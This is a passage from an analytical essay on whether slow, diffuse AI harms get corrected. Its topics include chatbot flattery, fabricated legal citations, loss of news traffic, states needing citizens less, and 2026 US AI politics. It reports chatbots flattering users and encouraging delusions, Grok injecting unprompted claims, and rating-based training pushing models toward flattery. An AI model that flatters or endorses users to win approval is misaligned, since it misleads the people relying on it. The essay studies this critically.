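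This wider contamination is still largely a prediction. Haber's examples are mostly errors that somebody caught, so we can't use them to estimate how many others remain. A court could find out more by checking a random sample of new filings and comparing them with filings from before 2022. The older filings are still in the archives and would give researchers an uncontaminated baseline, as the Greenland ice gave Patterson.

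### Institutions that need people less

Kulveit and colleagues' warning about states and economies is even more of a prediction. Governments still depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. There seems to be no study showing that a government has become less responsive to its citizens because AI replaced their work.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison, since their governments also need less from the public. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Victor Menaldo and Stephen Haber (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no harm to democracy. The idea that a state neglects people it does not need is plausible, but even its best-studied example is disputed.

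Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Kulveit's paper, suggest that the process might begin with teams of people and AI outcompeting people who work alone, before AI systems compete with people directly. If the people in these teams let the AI make value judgements for them, important work could gradually reflect human values less well, even though a person still signs it.

Some of the people affected would be easy to identify, because workers know when they lose their jobs. But they would mainly complain about lost income, which a government could replace with generous payments. The workers would then depend on a state that still had little need of them, so the payments could leave the political problem unsolved.

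Official statistics could record part of this change. If taxes on wages fell from half of a government's revenue to a fifth over 30 years, for example, its accounts would show the decline every year. People would still disagree about whether it was a harm. A general strike that failed because machines kept the country running would show the harm much more vividly, but by then the strikers would already have lost most of their leverage.

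### When a slow trend produces a sudden victim

The main objection to the third premise is that slow trends produce sudden, obvious failures. A chatbot that flatters everyone a little will sometimes encourage a delusion, and an office that relies on unchecked text will eventually publish something absurd. In May 2025, anyone could see that something was wrong with the chatbot Grok when it started bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. If campaigners can expect such failures, they don't have to wait for the public to notice a trend.

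Defenders of the argument can reply that a company will patch each episode and let the trend continue, much as leaded petrol returned to sale after the factory deaths of 1924. Whether a patch is enough depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose a million people use a flattering chatbot, and 1,000 of them suffer 100 units of harm each while the rest suffer one unit each. A patch that prevented every severe case would remove only about 9% of the total harm. If each severe case involved 10,000 units, the same patch would remove about 91%.

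Flattery may also return after a patch, because its cause remains. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. A company that trains its models on such ratings will keep pushing them toward flattery.

But an episode can also lead to reform that addresses much more than the harm its victims suffered. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, mostly outside the United States. The American law that followed in 1962 required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which mainly protected patients from useless medicines. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been campaigning for stricter drug laws, so a broader proposal was available when the public became alarmed. Campaigners worried about public knowledge might benefit from having their own proposal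 ready before the next chatbot scandal.

To tell whether a company had reduced a gradual harm or only fixed the severe cases, researchers would have to measure both ordinary conversations and severe cases before and after the change. For flattery, they could measure how often a model endorses users' behaviour in everyday quarrels. If a chatbot became safer for suicidal users but its endorsement rate stayed the same, the company would have fixed only the severe cases. If the rate also fell, changes prompted by identifiable victims would have helped people who never knew they were at risk.

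The closest to such data comes from Sharma and colleagues, who also examined conversations on which users had sent Anthropic feedback. In these conversations, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Shortly before that, an outcry had made OpenAI roll back its GPT-4o update. The increase is weak evidence that this episode did not correct the trend, because the conversations were with Claude, a different company's product, and the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

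### Whether the damage prevents its own correction

Some versions of the argument also claim that these harms weaken the press, courts and elections that would correct them, which might make each fix harder to obtain than the last. There is a little evidence for this on a small scale. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, users of the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, who can tell them when they are wrong.

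The press has a more direct problem, because readers may accept a chatbot's summary and never visit the site that did the reporting. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary and in 15% when they did not. A newspaper that loses half its visitors from search will have less money for investigations like those that exposed the Dutch childcare scandal.

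But publishers know what they are losing and can afford lawyers. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google over its AI summaries in September 2025. Judges also notice when lawyers cite cases that don't exist. Publishers and courts have a concentrated interest in protecting themselves, which may protect the public too, although a publisher could settle for a share of the revenue.

The evidence on elections is more reassuring, since Velez and colleagues found little effect from hidden persuasion. AI may also make correction easier, because software can check whether thousands of citations are real with very little effort. The damage would become self-reinforcing only if people's ability to catch errors declined faster than better tools and habits improved it. This could happen, especially if the same models wrote and checked the text, but the evidence so far does not show it happening.

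### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for doubt. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They argue that AI may advance quickly but people adopt it more slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and that this gives them time to notice problems and adapt while they remain in control.

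This is a good argument that governments' need for their citizens will not collapse suddenly, since a ministry cannot replace its staff as easily as someone can download an app. It is less reassuring about chatbots, which people can adopt without waiting for an organisation to change. ChatGPT already had more than 900 million weekly users when Contractor and Reyes wrote their paper.

Narayanan and Kapoor also include gradual harms, such as the erosion of social trust, pollution of the information ecosystem and decline of the free press, among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology. They want governments to make society more resilient, partly by protecting institutions that AI may weaken. Politicians would have to spend money on this before they could point to many victims.

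### The politics of 2026

American politicians paid a lot of attention to AI in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI probably did not decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that groups campaigning for AI safety did well.

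Voters evidently care about rising electricity bills, even though the harm is spread across many people and has no single sympathetic victim. But these bills are easy to notice, like inflation, a lost job, or the hours a child spends with a chatbot. WilmerHale did not include a decline in public knowledge among the main issues it listed.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and to pause advanced AI development. Superintelligent AI does not exist yet and so has no victims, which counts against the idea that politicians respond only to identifiable victims. However, the bill has not become law, and introducing a bill is much easier than withdrawing a popular product.

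The difference between future and existing systems may be less clear in practice. The bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits, and the magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that it would affect models already in use. If so, passing it could lead to a very large number of reversals, and people who depend on those models would oppose it.

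The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors could partly replace victims if they measured slow changes such as flattery as well as dangerous capabilities. The new Congress may demand more from January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign most laws. By early December 2026, the American government had not withdrawn any deployed AI system for making the public worse informed.
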